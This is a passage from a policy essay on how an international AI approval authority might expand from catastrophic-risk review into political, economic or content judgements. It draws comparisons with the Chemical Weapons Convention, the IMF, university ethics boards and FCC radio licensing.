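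The wording has drawbacks. A criminal who closely directed a model through a cyberattack would be supplying human oversight, so the second cause wouldn't apply, and reviewers bound by this list might have to approve a very effective hacking tool. The definition also excludes information publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this type. To apply that exclusion, reviewers would have to read the content of the model's answers and compare it with published material. Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government. It depends on who is acting, so an international authority that adopted it would have to decide which governments deserved the same treatment.

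The European Union's AI Act uses a much wider term, "systemic risk", for dangers from the most capable general-purpose models. The risk may arise from a model's reach in the European market or from foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". The definition sets no minimum death toll and lists no causes. Reviewers applying it would be within their mandate to ask whether a model would discriminate against a minority or degrade public debate.

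The EU's 2025 Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, is narrower. It names four risks that every signatory must assess if its models fall into this class: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first three resemble California's list. Harmful manipulation, which means distorting what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do, brings political speech back into scope. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, so the list is a minimum and wouldn't work as enumerated criteria.

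The table shows which of five hypothetical applications could involve a relevant harm under each definition. It leaves out the rules on size and generality, which would put several of the applications outside both laws.

| Application | SB 53 | AI Act | The Code's four named risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-design model | Yes, if it gives expert-level help with a biological weapon | Yes, through public health and security | Yes |
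| Labour-replacing agent | Only for serious crimes without human oversight, or for evading control | Yes, and job losses could arguably count | Only for loss of control or cyberattacks |
| Political persuasion model | No | Yes, through its effects on society | Yes, if it can manipulate people on a large scale |
| Censorship classifier | No | Arguably, through freedom of expression | No |
| Religious tutor | No | Arguably, if it taught discrimination widely | Only if it can manipulate people on a large scale |

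### Purpose in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The best precedent for judging purpose is the Chemical Weapons Convention. Many poisons have ordinary uses, and any fixed list of poisons goes out of date, so Article II defines all toxic chemicals and their ingredients as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". This rule is called the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't depend on poisoning anyone, and law enforcement.

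Chlorine shows why the Chemical Weapons Convention defines weapons by purpose. According to The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, a blog post on attacks in Syria, the world produces more than 55 million tonnes of chlorine a year, and it appears on none of the Convention's lists of controlled chemicals. It becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it to hurt people. Similarly, two laboratories could train identical protein models on identical data, one to find medicines and the other to find toxins. Reviewers who may not ask about purpose would have to treat both laboratories alike.

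But the criterion lets officials ask very little about purpose. The first category ends with "other peaceful purposes", so an official who dislikes a perfume or thinks a pesticide company is greedy has no ground for objecting. The applicant's word isn't enough, though, because the types and quantities of chemicals must fit the stated purpose. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this the "Principle of Consistency". A village waterworks with enough chlorine for a large city, for example, would have to explain why. AI reviewers could likewise use a declared purpose to predict what they should find in the data and code. If a hospital says it is building a model to read X-rays and the files are full of virus genomes, something is wrong, and reviewers can notice that without judging whether the X-ray model is worth building.

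Checking whether data and computation fit a stated purpose is less effective for general-purpose AI, because almost any data and any amount of computation are consistent with building a general assistant, and a copied model can quickly be put to a new use. Purpose tests can also reflect political compromises. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use tear gas on crowds at home but forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare.

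A more important difference is who applies the test and when. No international inspector approves each shipment of chlorine, and according to The Trench, the volumes make inspection impossible. The lists guide routine reporting and inspection, while governments must police the purposes of other toxic chemicals at home, as OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* explains. They may not do it well. In a 2008 statement, more than ten years after the treaty took effect, Woodward said it was still unclear how comprehensively they were implementing the ban. So the precedent supports a law that depends on purpose, but it gives much less support to having international officials judge the purpose of every large workload in advance.

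### Five applications

Suppose a company wants to train a model that designs enzymes for breaking down plastic. The reviewers need to know whether the training data include toxins or viruses that infect people, and whether the finished model could be used to make either more harmful. Both questions are about content, and both bear directly on the risk of mass death. The declared purpose also helps, because a company designing these enzymes has little reason to collect influenza genomes. The amount of computation helps less, because a specialised model might be dangerous far below any limit meant for general-purpose AI. But the reviewers have no safety reason to ask whether the enzymes will put recycling firms out of business, or whether voters in some member country dislike genetic engineering.

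A labour-replacing agent raises a different problem, because the same measurement can indicate both how dangerous it is and how many jobs it threatens. Suppose a software firm wants to train an agent to do the work of insurance clerks without supervision. Safety reviewers need to know whether it could break into computer networks, carry out AI research or escape its operators' control. They can find out from the training code and tests of the agent's abilities, and it makes no difference whether the agent replaces clerks or translators. But an agent that can work unsupervised for a week is harder to control than one that needs help every hour, and it also replaces more clerks. An official who wants to protect jobs can therefore refuse it by citing an accurate safety score. The best check is whether reviewers approved an equally autonomous agent that threatened nobody's job, such as one that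 runs a remote telescope.

The persuasion model is the hardest of the five. A political consultancy wants to train a model that writes a different message to every voter. The model wouldn't meet SB 53's definition, but Scher and colleagues list propaganda among the uses of AI that may enable extreme concentrations of power, and they worry that a superintelligence could invent new methods of psychological manipulation. Reviewers who share these concerns have to measure how persuasive the model is, and they can do much of this with politically neutral tests. They could test whether it changes volunteers' minds about the history of an imaginary city, or talks a guard into giving up a password. They don't need to see a leaflet or know who the client is, because a model that is too persuasive to be safe is unsafe whichever party uses it.

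But neutral tests could miss a model that has learned one country's hatreds in detail. It might be unimpressive in tests about imaginary cities and still be very good at inciting people to kill their neighbours. Reviewers could discover this only by reading what it writes about real groups, and they would then have to distinguish incitement from ugly campaigning. That is a real safety question, but it is also the one a government could most easily abuse to silence its opponents, whatever evidence the reviewers use.

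Next, suppose a ministry applies to train a classifier that flags posts hostile to the government so that platforms can delete them. Some governments, including China's, already require platforms to remove political content. Because the model only labels posts, it poses no plausible threat of mass death or loss of control. The reviewers may find the project repugnant, and human rights bodies may have good reason to condemn it, but refusing the application would be political review.

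A serious argument for considering purpose is that a tyranny AI made permanent could reasonably count as a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues include mass surveillance and police-state oppression in their list of risks. To act on this, however, reviewers would have to decide which governments were tyrannies, and some of the reviewers would work for those governments. Reviewers could also end up judging content if the authority exempted safety tools from its limits. A filter that blocks instructions for making nerve gas may work exactly like the ministry's classifier, so staff would have to read the labels to tell the two apart, although neither is dangerous.

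The last applicant is a seminary that wants a tutor to teach its doctrines to children. The reviewers should check the amount of computation, the method and the model's abilities, exactly as they would for a geometry tutor. They have no reason to read the catechism. Nobody should have an unguarded copy of a model that can explain how to grow anthrax, including the few sects that have welcomed the end of the world. A test of the model's knowledge of biology would find that danger whatever the applicant believed. The sponsor's intentions matter when the authority is deciding whom to trust with a dangerous model under guard. Because many people who expect the world to end are harmless, the authority should then judge intentions by what the group has done or planned, such as an attempt to buy pathogens.

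## How does a safety reviewer come to judge other things?

Reviewers who search a training archive for virus genomes will also learn what else is in it, but that doesn't explain why they would object to the other material. Sociologists and political scientists have studied how other organizations came to act outside their founding purposes. Their work suggests several ways an AI approval authority could do the same, though all of them are inferences from those other organizations. Officials can interpret vague rules more broadly, they may fear blame for approvals more than for refusals, and a shortage of chips can force them to compare harmless projects. Governments can trade approvals for favours, officials can attach conditions that applicants have little choice but to accept, and new staff can bring new concerns.

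Much of this research treats an international organization as an agent to which governments, its principals, have lent some authority. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "agency slack" for independent action by the agent that its principals don't want. Slack includes shirking, when staff do too little, and slippage, when they move policy toward their own preferences. The chapter also distinguishes discretion, which principals grant on purpose, from autonomy, which is the room for manoeuvre left after principals have set up their controls. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but they had little autonomy because the United States and other Security Council members constantly pressed them for particular results. An AI inspector could similarly be legally free to withhold approval but under instructions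 from their home government about when to do it.

### Words that stretch

Barnett and Finnemore (1999), in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, trace much of the power of international organizations to classifying things and fixing what words mean. Officials at the UN refugee agency strongly influence who counts as a refugee. International officials also helped widen the meaning of "security" from safety against invading armies to include human rights and the environment, which gave their organizations grounds to intervene in many more of a country's affairs. During the struggle against apartheid, for example, the Security Council came to classify human rights abuses in South Africa as a threat to security. Many people would applaud that decision, and it is easier to stretch a word when the cause is good. Barnett and Finnemore point out that officials draw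 authority from seeming neutral and technical, so a new definition of "safe" in an approval authority's handbook could pass as a technical update.

The IMF's purposes are so broad that even specialists disagree about whether it has exceeded them. Its founding articles mention high employment, high real income and the development of productive resources. According to Babb and Buira, from the 1980s the Fund used the goal of growth to justify requiring borrowers to privatize companies and open their markets. Joseph Gold, who had long run its legal department, objected that the purpose in the articles did not, in logic or in law, give the Fund jurisdiction over economic growth. *From Macro to Micro to "Mission-Creep"*, a legal paper defending the Fund, argues that its founders foresaw and provided for its concern with the structural causes of financial instability.

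The Fund now calls a subject within its remit "macro-critical". A former senior official told the political scientist Qi Liu that the mandate hadn't changed but the definition of "macro-critical" kept changing (Liu 2026, *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*). The definition of "catastrophic" could change in the same way. The publisher's model might make propaganda cheaper to produce, the propaganda might cause unrest, and the unrest might bring down a government that might have nuclear weapons. Each step is possible, so a reviewer who needs only a possible connection to mass death can object to almost anything. We could detect this change by comparing successive editions of the staff guidance. If the charter stays the same while the list of catastrophic risks grows and the refusals depend on longer chains of events, the definition is expanding.

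### Blame for approvals and refusals

Even under a precise charter, officials would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and they have more to fear from approving a model than from refusing one. If an approved model helps someone start an epidemic, everyone will know who approved it, but if officials refuse a harmless model, their mistake is very hard to prove and few people besides the applicant will care. Members of research ethics boards, which approve experiments on people, face a similar imbalance.

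Suppose an official expects 1,000 units of blame for approving a project that ends in disaster and 1 unit for refusing a harmless one. These numbers are invented, but the calculation works with any others. If the chance of disaster is p, approval costs the official 1,000p units on average and refusal costs 1 − p. Approval is the better choice only when

1,000p < 1 − p, or p < 1/1,001,

which is about 0.1%. At a risk of 0.5%, approval costs 5 units and refusal just under 1. The official therefore refuses, although 199 out of 200 such projects would turn out to be harmless.

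This isn't necessarily a mistake. If a disaster would be 1,000 times as bad as losing a good project, then 0.1% is the right threshold for everybody. If the disaster could kill millions of people, the threshold should probably be much lower. But it is very hard to tell whether a project's risk is above or below such a threshold.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, compare AI with medicines to explain why a safety reviewer comes to judge other things. They define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new drugs this way. It probably demands more evidence than a firm would want before a launch, but researchers know how to get that evidence. For instance, they know to look for liver damage and can count the cases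 in a large trial. The regulator also knows which molecule it is judging and which firm is responsible, and firms can't easily develop and sell a drug in secret.

The most advanced AI systems fit these conditions badly. People can modify a model after its approval, tests can miss dangerous behaviour, and many possible disasters have never happened, so nobody can give them well-founded probabilities. Experience won't provide those probabilities soon, because an official would need about 3,000 comparable projects without a single disaster to be 95% confident from the record alone that the risk per project was below 0.1%. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation may not exist yet, although better tests and lessons from lighter rules could help create them. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable, advocating "earnest consideration" of approval regulation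 for these systems, after some preparatory steps.

An official who has to decide in the meantime may be unable either to show that the publisher's model is dangerous or to get the estimate below 0.1%. "We couldn't rule it out" is a weak explanation for a refusal, so secondary objections are useful. If the official adds that the archive is inflammatory, or that the model will put translators out of work, some of the people who would have criticized the refusal will support it. Suppose this cuts the blame for a wrong refusal from 1 unit to 0.1. The threshold for approval then falls to about 0.01%. If a member government is grateful enough to cancel out the blame, the official has no reason to approve anything that carries any risk. These incentives apply even if the official has no opinion about the massacre or the translators.

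A powerful sponsor has the opposite effect. If turning down the national broadcaster would bring 20 units of blame, the threshold rises to about 2%. An official who puts each project's risk at 0.5% will then approve the broadcaster's and refuse the publisher's. The official treats the sponsors differently even while applying the same rule to both, which is to avoid blame.

Which objections are useful to the authority depends on whose opinion matters to it. Carpenter's history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power* (2010), attributes much of the agency's power to its reputation among the groups that watch it. An authority watched mainly by labour ministries would gain support by raising objections about jobs, while one watched mainly by interior ministries would gain more by raising objections about unrest.

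An objection that keeps changing is one sign that fear of blame is driving decisions. If the publisher removes the testimony and the official then objects to the publisher's business plan, probably neither complaint was the real reason. If fear of blame is the cause, secondary objections should also appear mostly when the safety tests were inconclusive and the applicant had no powerful friends.

### Scarce chips and scarce inspectors

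Between 1970 and the early 2000s, the IMF's resources fell from 14% to under 3% of world imports. Babb and Buira argue that the IMF therefore needed to ration its money through stricter conditions, although they think American pressure mattered more.

Rationing would change what AI reviewers have to decide. Suppose a cap on chip production, like the one in the MIRI draft, leaves 100,000 chips for new projects, and applicants with safe projects want 300,000. Officials can't use the safety review to choose among them, because all the projects have passed. The obvious way to choose is to ask which projects are worth the chips. Officials would probably pick a cancer model over a publisher's proposal for a third language model for a border province, and few people would be outraged. But they would have rejected the publisher on economic grounds, even if nobody had stretched a definition or disliked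 the publisher's archive.

Inspectors' time can run short too. Carpenter and Ezell note that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and an AI authority would have to build its staff from nothing. If the staff can handle only 40 of 100 safe applications this year, whoever sets the order of the queue decides which models people can train. Officials could avoid judging worth by using a lottery or strict order of arrival, but a celebrity chatbot would then sometimes go ahead of a vaccine project, which most people would find hard to defend.

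The sign of this route is that an applicant's chances depend on what other people have applied for. A hospital's application doesn't make the publisher's model more dangerous, so if the publisher is refused a permit it would have got in a month with fewer applications, the officials are comparing projects by value.

### Governments that trade approvals

A government that can hold up a project's approval can demand something in exchange, without persuading anyone that the project is unsafe. The MIRI draft would give the American and Chinese inspectors this power. Suppose a Chinese hospital chain applies to train a large diagnostic model, and the American inspector delays the approval until Beijing resumes exports of a rare metal. China holds up an American project in return. After some weeks the two governments settle, and both projects go ahead. Smaller countries would have less to bargain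 with, so a publisher in one of them might get its permit only after its government changed its vote at the United Nations.

The IMF offers some evidence of how a powerful member can steer an organization without formal control. The United States has never held a majority of the votes on the Fund's Executive Board, but Babb and Buira report that the staff consulted the American director before bringing a loan to the Board. Two of their arguments for mission push by the US Treasury could be adapted to AI. The first is that the Fund's economists had no obvious expertise in terrorism or money laundering when these subjects entered its loan programmes. The second is that the Fund went on promoting the free movement of capital after academic economists had begun to doubt the benefits. When an organization's demands fall outside what its own experts know, or conflict with what they believe, somebody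 outside is probably pushing for them. Babb and Buira describe some of their evidence as circumstantial, since the Fund's internal discussions weren't public.

AI approvals can show political review more directly. When a reviewer approves a workload it previously refused, something relevant to safety should have changed, such as the code, the security or a test result. If the file is the same and only diplomatic relations have improved, the approval was part of a trade between governments.

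### Conditions at a chokepoint

If a country can't reach agreement with the IMF, it loses the Fund's money and may also lose funding from other official lenders, such as the World Bank, and from private investors who treat an IMF programme as a seal of approval. Governments in a financial crisis therefore accept conditions that they would otherwise reject. Babb and Buira show that these conditions multiplied. The average programme contained 2 formal conditions about economic structure, such as privatizing a state company, in 1987 and 16 in 1997. The Fund also required more prior actions, which a government must carry out before it gets a loan. The average programme had fewer than 0.5 of these in the late 1980s and more than 5 a decade later, and Ukraine's 1997 programme had 45.

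A long list of conditions also gives staff more power when borrowers fail to meet them. A study of programmes from 1973 to 1997, cited by Babb and Buira, found that most governments missed their formal targets. Continued lending then depended largely on whether the staff recommended a waiver. So governments had good reason to please the staff, for instance by following informal suggestions that no loan document required.

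An approval authority would be an even tighter chokepoint, because anyone whose workload is above the threshold would have no legal alternative. Suppose the publisher has rented chips for the 18 days its run needs, and every week of delay costs money. An inspector mentions that approval by Friday would be much easier without the eyewitness accounts. The publisher removes them, and the authority records a quick approval with no refusal or dispute.

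Large companies could be more compliant than the publisher, because they will need later approvals too. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug firms try to keep the FDA's good opinion because their profits depend on a stream of new products. An AI company that releases a model every few months would have the same incentive, and might drop a controversial feature before any official mentioned it.

An outsider can look for this route by checking whether each condition reduces a risk that the reviewers have named. Limiting who may copy the finished model usually would reduce one, but removing the massacre accounts wouldn't. Informal conditions are harder to find because they aren't in the authority's files, so someone would have to ask applicants what they had changed and why.

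### New staff and new expertise

Senior officials can change what an organization does by hiring different people, without amending its charter. Liu used 630,500 job advertisements, published by 234 international organizations between 2007 and 2024, to measure what staff were supposed to work on. Liu studied two issues that suddenly became prominent, climate change around the Paris negotiations and AI after the release of ChatGPT. Organizations moved into the new subject only if their most powerful member had made it a priority. When that member lost interest, the work shrank, as climate work did in organizations dominated by the United States after Donald Trump won the 2016 election.

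In Liu's interviews with 14 staff members, these changes tended to start with senior officials who were guessing what their main member wanted, and governments hadn't usually ordered them. A government can therefore get the expansion it wants without asking for it, which makes it hard to tell whether staff or governments are driving the creep. Two former senior IMF officials said that when there was no crisis, the fund's leaders had to find other things to do to stay relevant. An authority that exists to prevent very rare catastrophes could have many years without a crisis, and so face the same pressure.

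Officials may also expand their work out of conviction. Barnett and Finnemore doubt the older theory that bureaucrats mainly want bigger budgets, since many officials at NATO and at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe opposed the recent expansion of their own organizations. Professional training affects which problems people notice. One task also leads to another. International organizations that set out to train police in poor countries found that professional police need courts, courts need lawyers, and lawyers need a code of law.

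An approval authority could follow a similar path. It might sensibly hire a psychologist to test whether models can manipulate their operators. The psychologist might then notice the same techniques in election leaflets and ask for a colleague who understands elections. A few years later, the authority could have an elections unit whose staff need applications to review.

Such a unit would be hard to close. *Global Governance Unbound?* (2024), an analysis of 3,571 research papers written by IMF staff, found that their research expanded moderately into subjects such as climate change and gender equality between 2004 and 2018. It argues that expansion creates groups with an interest in defending it, including the new specialists and the countries that benefit from their work. An early sign of this route would be job advertisements for specialists, such as labour-market economists, whom an authority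 limited to catastrophic risk has no obvious need to hire.

### What holds an authority back

Governments often object when international officials exceed their mandate. Liu quotes criticism of the IMF from two American administrations with very different views on climate policy. In 2023 a Treasury official under Joe Biden said the Fund should focus on macroeconomics and not be a climate expert. In 2025 Scott Bessent, Treasury Secretary under Donald Trump, complained that climate, gender and social issues were crowding out its main work. Governments that guard their sovereignty have even more reason to resist an authority that can stop projects on their territory.

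Governments can also cut an organization's money or staff. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (Heldt, Mello and colleagues, 2022) uses such reactions to measure slack in 16 UN institutions. It found slack where staffing rules favoured the organization and the organization also had either wide access to outside groups or both extensive powers and a vague mandate. The measure is indirect, because governments cut budgets for other reasons too, and it misses any slack that nobody punished. The findings still suggest that vague wording is most dangerous when officials have large powers and secure jobs. The Technical Body in the MIRI draft would have large powers and some of the vague wording, but its Director-General would be easier to control because the Executive Council could recall him or her.

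Punishing a reviewer for overreach can also damage the work that governments still want it to do. Several American administrations accused the World Trade Organization's appeal judges of exceeding their mandate and blocked the appointment of new ones. If a government withdrew its inspectors from an AI authority over a few political refusals, dangerous projects might go ahead sooner along with harmless ones.

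Vetoes protect the formal rules fairly well, but a new paragraph in the staff guidance may be added without a vote. Professional norms can help there. Gold's complaint about the IMF is one example, and Jacques Polak, who had developed the Fund's original monetary approach, similarly opposed adding the promotion of worldwide capital flows to its mission. In an authority staffed by security engineers, some might refuse to give an opinion on a sermon because they know nothing about theology. But Barnett and Finnemore warn that when an organization is full of people with the same training, they can stop noticing what outsiders need from them.

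Most of these restraints limit staff better than they limit governments. Close supervision makes it harder for an inspector to pursue a private cause, but it also makes it easier for a ministry to use the inspector for its own purposes.

A regulator's powers can grow without mission creep. According to Carpenter and Ezell, a 1906 law allowed the US government only to inspect drugs and remove them from the market. Legislators openly added review before sale in the 1930s and a requirement for proof that a drug works in 1962. Standards have also become easier in some areas, where the FDA now approves most drugs on early indicators, such as whether a tumour has shrunk, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. Carpenter and Ezell see no evidence that regulation moves in only one direction.

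### When an authority does too little

The theory of delegation predicts shirking as well as slippage, and shirking is most likely where effort is hard to observe. A regulator announces an approval publicly, but hardly anyone notices whether the regulator follows up. For new drugs approved in 2008, companies had completed 26 of the 85 further studies they had promised five years later, according to a study cited by Carpenter and Ezell. An AI authority's measures after approval, such as inspecting checkpoints, could lapse in the same way.

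Safety standards can also erode through a series of reasonable exceptions. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in her study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Barnett and Finnemore suggest that something similar happened at the UN refugee agency, which once insisted that refugees return home only voluntarily and in safety but gradually began to weigh these principles against other goals. In an approval authority, inspectors might let one training run start without a test that wasn't ready. Nothing goes wrong, so they do it again, and after 20 runs new staff don't know that the test was ever required. But 20 runs without incident are weak evidence of safety, because even if each carried a 1% risk of disaster, all 20 would pass safely about 82% of the time.

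Blame can also make officials lenient. Suppose the applicant is building a government's flagship model, and refusing it would bring an official 50 units of blame. A disaster might happen after the official retires or never be traced to the approval, so the expected blame for it falls from 1,000 units to 50. The official then does best by approving any project with a risk below 50%. Fear of blame is also least useful against the worst outcome. If an approved system killed everyone, nobody would be left to blame the official, so the official needs a better reason to guard against that risk.

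An authority could therefore be too lenient about catastrophe and too strict about everything else. *Global Governance Unbound?* reports that the IMF's newer subjects took limited staff time away from research on its core work. In an approval authority, the flagship model would be difficult to assess, and refusing it would make powerful enemies. Officials who wanted to look busy without that risk would spend their time on the publisher's archive, which would be easier to have opinions about and safer to refuse.

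## What happened to earlier reviewers of research and broadcasting?

Two kinds of American reviewer have existed long enough for their records to be used to test some of these predictions. University ethics boards decide whether research on people can go ahead, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses radio and television stations. The boards were meant to protect the people being studied, and the FCC's task was at least partly technical, but critics accuse both of judging content.

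Because both cases come from a pool of accused reviewers, they can help explain how drift happens but not how often.

### From medical experiments to interviews

In 1972 newspapers reported that government doctors had left about 400 Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis for decades to study the disease. Two years later Congress required ethics boards, formally called institutional review boards (IRBs), for federally funded research on people. *The Institutional Review Board as a Mirror of Scientific and Ethical Standards* (Rosnow, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues, 1993) describes the boards' original job as making sure that subjects gave informed consent, that their details stayed confidential and that everyone relevant had an equal chance to take part.

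The rules were written mainly for medicine, and nobody seems to have set out to supervise historians and pollsters. As early as 1966 the US surgeon general acknowledged that a large range of social research posed no personal risk to its subjects, in a statement quoted by the AAUP, an association of American professors. *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research*, a history based on government archives, finds that federal officials sincerely worried about surveys that invaded people's privacy and looked for ways to limit unnecessary review. But they took much less care in applying the rules to social science than in developing them for medicine.

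Universities then extended review further than the government required. The federal rules cover federally funded research, but many universities send all their other research to their boards too. Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is the Thing*, report that the board at Rutgers University regularly orders one of them to stop unfunded social research in case he recruits more participants than he had planned. An AI authority's reach could grow in the same way, without any action by its own staff. If a cloud company refused to host any training run without a letter from the authority, the publisher would need approval even for a run a tenth the size of the treaty's 10²² FLOP threshold.

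Boards also began to judge whether studies were well designed. Rosnow and colleagues, a committee of psychologists, trace this to medical trials, where it makes sense because a trial too small to answer its question exposes patients to danger for nothing. That reason is weaker for a questionnaire, and the committee couldn't agree on whether boards should judge design at all.

In 2005 a group at the University of Illinois led by C. K. Gunsalus gave the trend its usual name in a white paper, *Improving the System for Protecting Human Subjects: Counteracting IRB "Mission Creep"*. The group mainly complained that boards had taken on more work than they could handle and were concentrating on paperwork at the expense of difficult ethical questions. It blamed unclear definitions, the extension of federal rules to unfunded research, and fear of lawsuits and of having research programmes shut down.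 The fear of shutdowns had some basis, since federal regulators had suspended research at Duke University's medical centre in 1999 and at Johns Hopkins in 2001. The white paper therefore supports the idea that officials expand their reviews to avoid blame, but it is weak evidence of political bias.

### An experiment on political sensitivity

Better evidence of bias comes from an experiment by the psychologists Stephen Ceci, Douglas Peters and Jonathan Plotkin, published in 1985 as *Human Subjects Review, Personal Values, and the Regulation of Social Science Research*. They sent invented research proposals to 157 university boards. The proposals all described the same treatment of human subjects, but differed in how politically sensitive their topics were and in whether they raised ethical problems such as deception. Some of the sensitive proposals were for studies of discrimination against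 minorities, and others were for studies of "reverse discrimination" against white people.

Boards were about twice as likely to reject the sensitive proposals as the others. Ethical problems affected decisions on the other proposals but hardly affected those on the sensitive ones, which boards often rejected even when they had no such problems. Boards rejected proposals about reverse discrimination more often than those about discrimination against minorities. When boards explained why they had rejected a sensitive proposal, they most often cited the political impact that the findings might have.

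This experiment is close to the comparison an outsider would want to make for an AI authority, in which only the politics change and the danger stays the same. But it is 40 years old and covers a single subject, and even *How institutional review boards threaten groundbreaking research in higher ed*, a Good Science Project article critical of the boards, calls the evidence tentative. The experiment doesn't show how often boards blocked real studies for political reasons.

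Federal rules already discouraged this reasoning, which makes the result especially relevant to charter drafting. Under a clause dating from 1981, boards were not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of the research. This exclusion covers almost exactly the reason the boards gave. But AAUP points out that under the same paragraph of the rules, boards are supposed to weigh risks against "the importance of the knowledge" that a study may produce. A member who thinks a study of reverse discrimination is politically harmful can call the knowledge unimportant. AAUP adds that the rules don't provide for an appeal when a board rejects a study, so a researcher has no obvious way to enforce the exclusion.

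Boards sometimes state a political reason openly. In 2009 Ceci and Maggie Bruck described a study in which children would watch a four-minute video of a boy falsely accusing a firefighter of hitting him. The researchers planned to ask the children afterwards why he might have lied. One board rejected the study because it thought showing children public servants in a negative light was unethical. Boards at two other universities approved the same proposal, which the National Science Foundation was funding.

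Reviewers can also mistake a sensitive topic for a risky one. In the Association for Psychological Science's *'Sensitive'-Topics Research*, psychologists recall that their review board insisted, without supporting data, that questions about trauma and sex carried more than minimal risk. The board's insistence delayed or derailed many projects, and some researchers and students gave up asking about these topics. The psychologists later found a growing literature suggesting that such questions are mostly harmless. An AI reviewer could similarly assume that a model trained on accounts of a massacre must be more dangerous than one trained on cookery books, instead of testing both models to check.

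### What the boards' defenders can point to

Records of real applications look much less alarming than the 1985 experiment. The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* summarizes a 1987 survey of political science departments and their boards. At institutions where both the department and the board replied, boards approved 159 political science proposals unchanged and 22 after changes, and rejected none. In a survey from the 1970s, between 96% and 99% of researchers and board members agreed that review had protected subjects at least to some extent.

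This could be consistent with the experiment for a few reasons. Political scientists may have proposed milder studies than the ones Ceci and colleagues invented, or avoided topics they expected to cause trouble. A refusal rate also leaves out most of what boards do. One teaching hospital's board, studied in 1984, refused none of 168 new proposals but commented on nearly two thirds of them and deferred 13. Researchers later resubmitted nine of the deferred proposals successfully and dropped the other four. An AI authority could also report no refusals while changing what most applicants built.

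The 1970s survey also found that 49% of behavioural and social scientists thought boards made judgements they weren't qualified to make, compared with 21% of board members from those fields. The gap may arise because reviewers are poor judges of their own overreach, but applicants also have an interest in complaining about it.

Some defenders of review argue that research outside medicine can also hurt people. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin, quoted in Social Science Space's *International Debate*, called a proposal to exclude most social science from review a major step backwards, because intrusive questions can do harm that isn't physical. She has a point, since a leaked interview about an abortion could ruin someone's life. In *Institutional Review Board*, Domenech Rodríguez, Corralejo and colleagues (2017), who serve on boards themselves, see the boards as colleagues who can improve a study's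 methods. That defence also supports the concern about mission creep, because help with methods was not part of the boards' original job.

Boards can be too lenient as well as too strict. In a 1982 experiment that the National Academies also summarize, 22 boards reviewed three identical proposals, all with serious ethical issues, flawed designs and incomplete consent forms. Their judgements varied, and a substantial number approved the flawed designs. The chair of one board replied that judging scientific design wasn't a board's responsibility. The experimenters thought boards did too little while some critics were complaining that they did too much, and the two groups disagreed about what the mandate was.

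The federal government eventually narrowed the rules. In July 2011 it proposed changes that partly reflected researchers' complaints, according to *From anonymity to “open doors”*. Most of the final version, known as the 2018 requirements, took effect in January 2019. It excludes journalism, oral history, biography and some similar work from the definition of research. It also widens the exemptions for surveys and interviews, adds one for harmless behavioural experiments with consenting adults, and ends yearly re-approval for many low-risk studies.

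This shows that a reviewer's reach doesn't always grow. But the revision took effect more than seven years after it was first proposed, and universities may still require more review than the government does. Morris and colleagues argued in 2025 that the system is more protective than ever, so protective that the harm to science far outweighs the benefits. They rely on selected cases, some from their own careers, so their account is better evidence of continuing frustration than of a trend.

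The frustration also matters for safety. *The Ethics Police?*, an interview study of board members, cites research suggesting that researchers who feel a board has treated them unfairly may be more likely to feel justified in avoiding its rules. If AI developers reacted the same way, political refusals would give them a reason to conceal workloads from an authority that depends on honest declarations.

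An applicant can also come under pressure after a reviewer has properly approved the work. In 2020 the board at Bridgewater State University in Massachusetts approved a psychology survey on how metaphors affect opinion. Participants read a passage that used a violent or medical metaphor for either COVID-19 or Black Lives Matter. After students complained, university administrators announced that they were reviewing the use of the survey, and FIRE (2021), a free speech group, objected. An AI permit would likewise protect the publisher only if officials outside the approval process could not reopen the decision.

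### Radio licences and the public interest

American radio licensing began with a technical problem. Under a 1912 law, the Secretary of Commerce could not refuse a licence, and by 1926 stations were interfering with each other's signals. The Radio Act of 1927 created a commission that could refuse licences and required it to license stations that served the "public convenience, interest, or necessity", but denied it any power of censorship. The FCC inherited both the standard and the ban when it took over in 1934.

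An early refusal involved a real danger to listeners. John Brinkley, famous for implanting goat glands in men to restore their virility, owned a station in Kansas. On air, he read out letters from people he had never examined and prescribed medicines for them. The commission refused to renew his licence in 1930. A federal appeals court upheld the decision, reasoning that officials had considered only the station's past conduct and had not examined any broadcast in advance.

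The next year the commission refused to renew the licence of a Los Angeles station run by Robert Shuler, a Methodist minister who used it to attack city officials, Catholics and Jews. The same court upheld that decision too, and again found no censorship. Within two years, reasoning that courts had accepted for dangerous medical advice was being applied to offensive speech about politics and religion. The ban on censorship hadn't changed, but the courts read it more narrowly than its wording suggests.

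The Supreme Court went further in *NBC v. United States* (1943). The FCC had restricted the contracts that national networks could impose on local stations, and the networks argued that the FCC was only supposed to prevent radio interference. The Court disagreed, five votes to two. Justice Felix Frankfurter compared the FCC to a traffic officer who must also determine "the composition of that traffic". There weren't enough frequencies for everybody who wanted one, and Congress had told the FCC to choose among them according to the public interest.

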